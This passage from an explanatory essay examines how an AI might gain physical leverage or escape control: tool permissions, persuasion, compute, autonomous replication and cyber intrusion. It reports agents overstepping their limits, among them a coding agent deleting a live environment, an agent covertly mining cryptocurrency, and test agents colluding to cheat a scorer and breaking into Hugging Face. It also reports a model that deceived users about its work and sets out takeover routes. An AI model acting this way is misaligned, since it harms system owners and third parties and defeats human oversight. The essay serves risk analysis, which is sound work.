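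*Contra EY* objects that simulation would have to be both perfect and feasible to run. Its main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which at the time gave only one stable shape for each protein and could not handle several proteins together. Later versions can handle several together, so that part of the objection is out of date, but predicting a protein's shape is still far from producing a working machine.

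An AI probably would not need perfect predictions. Yudkowsky points out that civil engineers only have to design one bridge they understand, with a margin for error, and do not have to know whether any arbitrary structure will stand. An AI could likewise keep to designs it can simulate well. This would work best for things close to what people already know how to build, but the fastest routes depend on machinery that nobody has built.

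Forethought's paper makes the broadest case that change could be fast. It defines "AI research effort" as the total amount of research-relevant thinking that AI systems do. This could grow about 25-fold a year, because the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year while the supply of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Even in the paper's conservative scenario, with no larger training runs, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has caught up with human effort, or about ten-million-fold over the following decade.

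*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that a century of technical progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in total research effort. That figure already allows for researchers getting in each other's way and for ideas becoming harder to find. *Contra EY* relies on the second effect, citing a finding that the research effort behind steady progress in chips had grown 18-fold since 1971. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* then rounds its figure up to 1,000-fold and multiplies it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The resulting 10,000-fold increase is still only a thousandth of the growth in the paper's conservative scenario, so it concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

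That last factor of ten is an assumption, and much depends on it. It holds only if more thinking can make up for experiments that take six months. The paper gives reasons for optimism. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the most informative experiments, get more out of old data, and run tests in parallel, eventually with robots. These would all reduce the number of six-month waits without shortening any of them.

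The paper also points out that overall progress is an average. A decade could bring a century's worth of progress overall but none in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. A route to physical leverage can go no faster than its slowest necessary step, so a particular route could take decades even if the forecast is right. But an AI could choose among routes, and would presumably prefer one with few slow steps. To rule out a fast takeover, the critics would have to show that every route has a slow step, including routes nobody has thought of.

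Both sides largely agree that people would do the physical work at first. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform manufacturing, describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers, and estimates that this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories come later. Forethought expects a fairly gradual start for the same reason. *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, suggests that an AI could use human infrastructure until it had developed something better.

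That dependence might not alarm anyone, because workers with good wages and plenty of orders do not usually see their factory as a danger. The slow part of the route could therefore continue openly for years.

Forethought's tenfold speed-up would shorten the essay's 30 years to three. This is a rough estimate, because an average speed-up may not apply to any given project. Three years would be plenty of time to shut down a project that people had recognised as dangerous, though many armies take longer than that to buy a new weapon. If Yudkowsky's week is closer to the truth, people would have to notice and respond within days, which most institutions could not do.

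### Evidence that would decide it

Researchers could help settle the dispute by recording how many rounds of building and testing an AI-designed device needs before it works, and whether that number falls as AI improves. Rapid progress in mathematics or programming would not settle it, because neither needs a laboratory. The count should include devices unlike any made before, since people have already spent a century correcting mistakes in familiar designs. If unfamiliar devices began to work at the first or second attempt, Yudkowsky's argument would become much stronger. If better AI kept shortening the design work but the number of rounds stayed the same, that would favour the critics.

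Researchers could also test how well simulations predict experiments outside the range of the data they were built on. A simulation that is accurate only for known materials would save an AI few experiments with new materials, which matter most.

It would also help to know what takes up the time in real projects. Moderna had its first batch of vaccine in 45 days, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Some of that time was spent protecting patients, which a builder who did not care about safety could have skipped, and some was spent finding out whether the vaccine worked, which any builder would need to know. A similar breakdown for new factories would separate the months spent waiting for permission or money, which an AI might find ways to avoid, from the months spent waiting for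 parts and test results. If most of the delay came from waiting for permission and money, the critics' figure of 30 years would look much too long.

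## Tools, permissions and human helpers

An AI may already have an email account because its operators wanted it to answer mail, whereas it may have to wait years for a new factory.

A language model produces only text. Tool access means that another program reads the text and acts on it. The developer gives the model a list of tools and a format for requesting each one. To send an email, the model writes a request with an address, a subject line and a message. The program recognises the format, checks the request against the agent's permissions and passes it to the mail server. It then adds the result to the model's input as text, and the model writes its next request. The model can use the same loop to buy goods, change files or, if someone has connected the program to a controller, start a pump.

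Whether a model's words are advice or an action depends on the tools it has. If it writes "Pay the decorator £400" in a chat window, a person still has to read the message and make the payment in a banking app, but a model with a payment tool can send the money by writing an equivalent request.

A person can approve a tool once, approve each request before the program carries it out, or review the results afterwards. Approving each request gives the most protection, because nothing happens until somebody answers, however fast the model is. It is also the most tiresome option, and someone who confirms forty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

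An agent can bypass an approval step just by failing to ask if the step depends on the model, but not if the program around the model enforces it. OpenAI trained Operator, an early agent, to ask for consent before irreversible actions, but Stix and colleagues recount that it still made a purchase for a user who had only told it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which agents never receive the card details and every purchase requires a security check. Users review the items and the total, then approve with something like a fingerprint (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

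People approving an AI's request can only judge what they can see. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Human approval would offer little protection if it relied on such a model's own description of its request.

### Personal agents in December 2026

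The wallet is for Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, works around the clock and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Depending on what its user connects, a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots are on by default for companies with an Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

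The main rival to OpenAI's Dots is Muse, Meta's free AI agent. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but most of them may never have used a Dot, which requires a paid plan. Neither figure measures how much access people have given their agents, because an agent that can only read a calendar counts as much as one that can also spend money.

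Both companies have reasons to want more delegation. Steele writes that OpenAI wants agents to eventually have more control over purchases. Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions, so it has little reason to make buying slower.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose that employers who want to know whether an agent is safe look at three things they can inspect and change: the deployment context, the affordances and the permissions. They think judging safety by the agent's capabilities is impractical for now, because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous.

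An AI's deployment context combines the environment it works in with the use it is put to. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army and an AI that helps the army select targets share an environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context. Stix and colleagues reserve that label for settings where a malfunction could do severe harm and is likely to spread because of complexity and lack of time. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

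For each affordance, they recommend asking whether the job requires it and what else it would make possible. Permissions should then be as narrow as the job allows, a rule that security engineers call least privilege.

The journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot, an ordinary office agent that turned down a radio invitation, drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions and helped with an insurance form by finding the lease and checking the budget. Suppose a small firm gives its office manager an agent for similar work. The context is not high-stakes, since a bad week would mean missed meetings and some embarrassing letters, but the agent's affordances need more thought.

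| Affordance | What the job needs | What else it allows | Narrower permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Answering routine mail | Writing as the manager to staff, customers and the bank | Draft freely, send after approval |
| Shared files | Finding the lease, checking the budget | Changing or deleting records | Read only, in selected folders |
| Payment card | Ordering supplies | Buying from anyone who will sell | Approval for each purchase |
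| Opening new accounts | Nothing | Using services that nobody at the firm knows about | None |

The table doesn't depend on how clever the agent is, so it would still apply after an upgrade to a better model. But the measures in the last column also make the agent less useful. A manager who has to approve every email saves less time, and will be tempted to let the agent send the easy ones without approval, then most of the others. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as AI improves, and add that an advanced system might persuade people to give it more access. Their framework is most useful while employers can still freely choose what to hand over.

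### The Amazon outage of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage in a system that lets customers explore what they spend on AWS. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article, attributed the outage to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and that it decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment".

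Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It described a brief interruption to one service in one of its 39 regions and said that no customer had contacted the company about it. It did not deny that an AI tool was involved but called this a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon did not address the claim that Kiro had deleted the environment in its reply.

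Employees also told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had caused a second incident. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The accounts of the permissions are mostly consistent. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it deploys changes, but that it had inherited its operator's elevated permissions. Employees said the company treated AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, according to the Financial Times text reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for their changes, but not in this case.

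Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The misconfigured role would have given any tool or engineer using it the same access, but it doesn't explain why Kiro chose to delete the environment. An engineer might have hesitated before deleting a system that customers were using. Amazon seems to have seen the value of a second opinion, because it now requires peer review for access to live systems.

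Kiro was working on a task that engineers had given it, with access they had also given it, and neither account describes any hostility. In another case from 2025, which Stix and colleagues cite, an agent deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. The harm in both cases was small and local because of the limits on what the agent could reach, and in Amazon's case people restored the service the same day or the next.

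### People who do the physical work

An agent that needs physical work done can pay for it, instruct someone who already takes instructions, or persuade someone who has no other reason to help.

OpenAI already promotes its AI agents, called Dots, for tasks that involve instructing people. For example, it suggests using a Dot to spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. The volunteers then turn up at the new times, probably without asking who set them. Dots will soon have their own email addresses too, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026).

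An AI could also pay people to do physical work. A plumber offered a normal job and a deposit seldom needs to know why the work is wanted, so the AI would need to be persuasive mainly when people had grounds to refuse.

#### Open persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well leading AI models and human persuaders persuaded 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

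The AI models moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win up to £1,000. They still trailed by 4.1 points after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

The AI's advantage in persuasion disappeared when the researchers made it write at human length and speed, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once. The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims the AI could fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

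The fourth experiment tested whether people would give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

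The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, mostly after about ten months.

#### Covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone might try to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it, starting with four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other participants kept the ordinary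 chatbot, and some had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

The chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Rarity explains only part of the result, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even the people the message reached moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention is much weaker than a long argument, but users were still more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

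#### Recruiting people for harm

Neither experiment shows that an AI could recruit people to do serious harm. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is respectable and takes seconds, and nobody in either study had to break the law, take a physical risk, keep a secret or travel. Persuading someone to support basic income is very different from persuading them to act on it. The persuasion also faded, and a helper on a long project would have to stay convinced for months. An AI could keep talking to the helper, but the studies did not test whether that works.

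The studies also do not show that recruitment would fail. They measure average effects, while a recruiter who contacted 100,000 people might need only five to agree. But making a plainly criminal proposal to that many people would create thousands of potential witnesses. An AI could avoid this by offering jobs that look ordinary, which would require little persuasion. The covert study's main obstacle would also matter less, since a job offer is a natural reason to start a conversation.

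The more likely way for an AI to find helpers is to offer people odd but lawful jobs. Data on how often people accept such jobs from an AI, and when they start asking questions, would be better evidence about this route than either experiment.

### Taking access back

People who grant access through an account can usually withdraw it. oaoage's *dots* (2026) reports that users can see what their agent, called a Dot, is working on and delete its tasks. Closing the app does not stop the agent, because it runs on its own cloud computer.

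According to OpenAI, company administrators can restrict which files and emails ChatGPT reaches through connected apps, and each user's existing Google or Microsoft permissions still apply. That stops an agent from seeing more than its user can. But Kiro also worked within its operator's permissions, which were too wide. Other businesses have some power to block agents, and some retailers already ban them.

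Withdrawing an agent's access prevents its next action, but does not recall an email it has sent or restore a file it has deleted. It may also miss accounts that the agent opened for itself, which is why the office agent in the table has no permission to open any. Withdrawing access becomes harder once a firm can't operate for a day without the agent.

Human helpers are harder to stop than software. If an agent has hired a contractor, sent the address and paid half the fee, the contractor will probably turn up on Monday even if the firm running the agent deleted it on Friday. To prevent the visit, someone would have to find the booking and cancel it.

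## Acquiring computing power

Deleting an AI agent stops it only if no other copy is running. Every running copy needs computing power, because chips must carry out a long calculation with the numbers in the model's weights file to produce each word.

A second copy of an AI can start work as soon as it has suitable chips to run on, whereas a firm that wants a second good engineer has to find and hire one, then wait for them to start. With a thousand times the compute, an AI could run a thousand copies simultaneously, or fewer copies that work faster.

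Computing power alone doesn't give an AI physical power. It lets the AI run more copies of itself, but they speed up only the steps of a route that happen on a computer. A law firm that doubles its staff can likewise read twice as many contracts, but the court won't hear its cases any sooner.

### Running a model and training one

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes running one freely downloadable model on two data-centre chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and a smaller one on a single chip for $1 to $2 an hour. Training is the process that produces a model's weights, and for a leading model it keeps many thousands of connected chips busy for weeks or months. An AI that only needs to keep running has to find chips to run on, but one that wants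 to build a better successor probably needs a very large data centre, or the help of a company that has one.

An AI can be given computing power, rent it or steal it, and different people can stop it in each case. If the company that runs the AI provides the chips, it can normally switch them off, although the AI may use them for something the company did not intend. A cloud provider that rents out chips can close the account, but it needs a reason to suspect a customer who pays on time. If an AI uses somebody's machines without permission, the owner has the right to take them back and only needs to notice the theft.

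### Rivalling humanity by number

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat people through numbers alone, without being cleverer, if they worked together. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so he reasoned that whoever trained the first human-level AI would already have enough chips to run an enormous number of copies.

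Karnofsky took two figures from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, for the case where such an AI arrives around 2036. Training it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and running one copy would take about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

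The compute used to train the model could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is roughly 6% of the world's working-age population and over a thousand times Google's staff. If training had taken three months, the same chips could run four times as many copies at once. Karnofsky treated this number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more chips and look for ways to run on less computing power.

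A developer that spent all its money on training an AI could probably still run copies of it. The developer would still have any chips it owns, and investors who funded the training when success was uncertain would probably provide more money once it had succeeded.

People could also shut the servers down, so Karnofsky thought the AIs would need machines nobody was likely to switch off, perhaps because a human ally had rented them or their owner believed they were doing ordinary work. On this view, choosing to run only a few AIs would not remove the danger, because the world would still be full of chips onto which one escaped AI could copy itself.

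Several of Karnofsky's inputs now look out of date. The training figure was a forecast for 2036 and is far above current practice. California's law on the largest developers applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a ten-thousandth of his figure. The running figure came from estimates of the human brain's computing power, and real models now offer a better guide. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each word fragment and writes 50 fragments a second needs about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. If it took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, the same computing power could run about 300,000 copies for a year, which is roughly the workforce of one very large company and too few to rival humanity.

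The estimate also treats the computing power needed to run each copy as fixed. Developers now improve results by letting a model work through intermediate steps before it answers, which Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling. A copy that works through more steps needs more computing power, so fewer copies can run at once on the same chips.

Other changes raise the estimate. Developers have far more compute than any one training run uses. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page from a research group that tracks the industry, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Each copy also writes much faster than a person and works around the clock. A few million copies may be a better guess than 300,000, though nobody can say how many human workers that equals.

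Running many copies helps an AI only if the copies cooperate. Copies of one model have more reason to agree than AIs from rival companies, but they may be following different instructions from different users. Even hundreds of millions of copies working together as office workers would still have to get somebody to give them access to a factory.

### Tests of autonomous replication

To copy itself without its developer's help, an AI would have to obtain chips, load its weights onto them, start the model and keep it running. Researchers call this autonomous replication.

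*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tests the parts of self-replication separately, with 86 tasks in 20 families. Where possible, it simulates payment firms and cloud providers. The five leading models it tested could rent cloud machines and copy out model weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves. The paper concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves but were improving rapidly.

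The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept using the test. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best success rate on 11 of the 20 families was under 5% in early 2023, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The models did best at obtaining money and compute and worst at installing themselves on machines and staying there. AISI saw no model spontaneously try to replicate.

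AISI treats failure on these tasks as better evidence than success. A model that fails at the individual steps probably can't complete the whole process, but it might also fail to combine steps it can do separately. If each of four stages independently succeeded 60% of the time, all four would succeed about 13% of the time. An agent could try again, but each failed attempt gives people another chance to notice.

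Air and colleagues, who work with Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told each model to break into a prepared server and leave a working AI model on it, without further human help. The table shows how far three generations of Anthropic's Claude got, excluding runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Released | Broke into the server | Copied the weights | Left a working model |
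|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three could get into this easy target, so the progress came in the later stages, where the models AISI tested in 2025 had struggled. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, which refused in more than half of its runs.

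The Claude and GPT models installed a freely available model called Qwen rather than copying themselves, because their own weights sit on company servers that they could not reach from the test. This shows that they can set up an AI on an unfamiliar machine, but it does not show that they can escape. The Qwen models tried to copy their own weights and succeeded in 0% to 33% of attempts, depending on the version. One of them spread through three more machines in under three hours, with each copy setting up the next.

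Those servers were much easier to break into than most real ones. Each had a single simple weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the models where to look. Few servers on the open internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think finding them would probably be the main obstacle, though they did not test this. If an AI found such servers, it could spread faster than people usually respond. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder.

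Some tests cover why an agent might replicate as well as whether it can. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent must keep a service available while an automated process repeatedly scales it down to save resources. Such an agent might copy itself because its job seems to require it, even if it has no wish to survive.

As these scores rose, developers relaxed their rules on replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer counts replication among the abilities that trigger a stricter level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

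#### Two studies that disagree

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of this evidence as part of their review of 19 studies. They looked at eight properties that theorists associate with loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, self-preservation, strategic deception, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training that seemed to go well). Three of them separately judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

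Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on replication "speculative", their lowest grade. Only two of the studies they reviewed dealt with it. Pan and colleagues (2025) found evidence that models could replicate, while *RepliBench* found evidence that they could not. Uuk and colleagues thought both studies measured replication reasonably well, so the grade reflects the conflicting findings more than any flaw in the methods.

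Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the tasks. Pan and colleagues gave their model direct access to the machine it was to copy itself to, and it succeeded 70% of the time. *RepliBench* also tested whether models could obtain and keep a machine, which a model may be unable to do even if it can copy itself.

The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the jump from 6% to 81%. Including that result would strengthen the case that models can replicate, but it would not remove the doubt about whether they can do so in real conditions. Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible research may never remove that doubt, since nobody should release a replicating agent onto the internet. Tests may also understate what models can do, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

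### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the clearest documented case of an agent using compute without permission. While the team was training an agent called ROME, a firewall reported a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, the use of computers to earn digital money. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred, they compared the times with their training records and found that ROME was responsible. It had diverted chips allotted for its training to mining, without copying itself.

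An AI agent secretly started mining cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to and its tasks did not require it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team behind the agent tightened its restrictions and changed its training.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* cautions that ROME did not consciously decide to go rogue. It describes the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The warning about motive is sensible, but it is not obvious how mining would have helped the agent with tasks that did not call for it. Whatever the cause, the owner loses the use of the same chips. A firewall that monitored traffic regardless of the agent's assigned task ended this episode.

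### Large data centres and small computers

Acquiring a lot of compute unnoticed is hard. A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A site of that size has neighbours, a grid connection and creditors, so officials would know where it was, though they might not be able to cut its power quickly.

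The chips also cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. An owner who has paid that much is likely to notice when a thousand of them are diverted to other work. Manufacturers can often trace a chip to its first buyer, but this does little to identify who is using it if the buyer rents it out by the hour.

Cloud providers can use identity checks to refuse a customer before renting out any computing power. These checks stopped most models in early 2025, but by that summer getting compute had become one of the tested tasks that models did best, at least with simulated services. Identity checks also can't reveal an AI if a real person has signed the contract for it.

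These limits weaken as the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that vary widely. One found that prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, while another found falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold on two mathematics tests.

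How fast costs fall matters a great deal to Karnofsky's argument. Suppose somebody can afford to run 300,000 copies of a human-level AI. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the same money will run 300 million copies in under three years. If they fall 3.23-fold a year, it will take nearly six. Neither rate is certain to apply to work that is harder to score than a benchmark.

However, cheaper compute also helps the companies and governments trying to find an escaped AI. If the AI can afford to run a thousand times as many copies, so can they, and they will probably have newer models. Falling costs therefore do more to help an escaped AI survive or do damage than to help it outnumber the AIs that people still control.

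Openly released weights are a more lasting problem, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers but can't recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud in the July 2026 intrusion. OpenAI said afterward that it was further restricting access to its weights, which is impossible for a model that is already public.

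AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If the gap of four to seven months also holds for replication, there may already be an open model that can replicate itself as well as Claude Opus 4.6 can. Its weights would be free to download, so it could skip one of the hardest steps, stealing them.

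An AI scattered across small machines would have trouble improving itself, because training a leading model needs many chips with fast connections between them. It could refine the model it had or switch to a better open one, but it would probably fall behind the models in the big data centres. If the AI stayed with its developer instead, the developer would supply the chips, pay for the electricity and run more copies whenever demand rose, as long as it believed the copies were doing their jobs.

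## Breaking into computer systems

An AI running on its developer's chips can use only the accounts and machines that people have connected to it, unless it gains access to others without permission, which is called cyber intrusion.

An intruder's power depends on which systems they can access and control. At a dairy, for example, an intruder who can only view information can read recipes, invoices and passwords. One who controls the office computers can also change orders, delete accounts or lock out the staff. To spoil the milk directly, the intruder would have to control equipment such as the pumps and heaters, which usually run on separate computers called industrial controllers.

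Breaking into a company's office network can be much easier than getting from there to the systems that control its pumps. Some equipment, including many weapons, has no connection that a hacker could use. The intruder also has to know what the equipment does, and can't tell from a label such as V-114 whether a valve holds back boiling water or supplies water for rinsing the floor. Some safeguards involve no computer, such as a spring-loaded safety valve, which opens at the same pressure whatever the software commands.

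Intruders can cause physical effects without controlling any equipment if the owner shuts it down in response. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company stopped the pipeline as a precaution, and filling stations ran dry over the next few days. The criminals did not control the pumps, so they could not prolong the shortage once the company decided to restart.

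### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackout

Code can destroy machinery. Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, though neither has admitted it.

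The security firm Symantec traced work on Stuxnet to 2005, about four years before most of the damage. According to The New York Times, its makers tested it on real centrifuges of the type Iran used. They also reportedly needed people to carry it into the plant, whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

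The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which Timothy B. Lee uses as an example of quick recovery, also took months to prepare. The attackers had been inside the power companies' networks for at least six months, according to an analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. The blackout lasted only hours, but some control centres were still not fully working two months later.

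Both attacks took far longer to prepare than their main effects lasted. AI could shorten the reading and programming involved, but somebody would still have to obtain a centrifuge to test on. The modest damage is weaker evidence about what is possible, because Stuxnet's makers wanted it to stay hidden and so had it break centrifuges slowly enough to look like ordinary faults. An attacker who didn't need to hide might do more damage in less time.

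### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems about breaking into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with each other, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at the company for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It did not check how much of Hugging Face the agents had reached or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

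The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had found a general way to work out the answers, but they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were worried about, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. It also reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the problems, and that 93% of the problems the agents discussed were among them.

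At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own programs on 41 of the servers that provide its live service and gained full control of at least one. Axios reports that they also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal and an account at another service, and read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI itself. They did not target any physical equipment.

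Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Fortune (2026). A failed attempt to break into software often changes nothing, so an agent can try again a second later. But thousands of failed attempts to control a turbine might trip its safety systems, damage it or bring an engineer to investigate.

Some agents saw what the others were doing and declined to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. An AI attack on physical equipment could involve similar disagreements, but a few refusals may make little difference among 700 participants.

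### How long it took to notice

The table combines OpenAI's dates with those that Hugging Face published, as summarised by Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since first recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Agents first act on an outside system | 0 |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 2 |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 4 |
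| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 7 |
| 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert | 10 |
| 20 | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents | 11 |

Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems two days after they entered production, which is fast for company security. But it could only block access to its own systems. OpenAI could stop the agents, but it took another week to learn that they were responsible. In the meantime, the agents kept operating inside OpenAI's network, where they gained administrator access on the day of the alert.

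OpenAI could have intervened earlier. In late May, an internal team saw one agent communicating without permission and others using the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing, but the people in charge of the repair had not realized that agents had been working together.

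The delay was therefore eight days counting from when agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, 22 days from the June alert, and nearly eight weeks from the internal team's observations in May. The last two figures are more worrying for the condition that people must notice and respond before an effect becomes irreversible, because somebody had noticed, but the information did not reach anyone who understood it and could stop the test.

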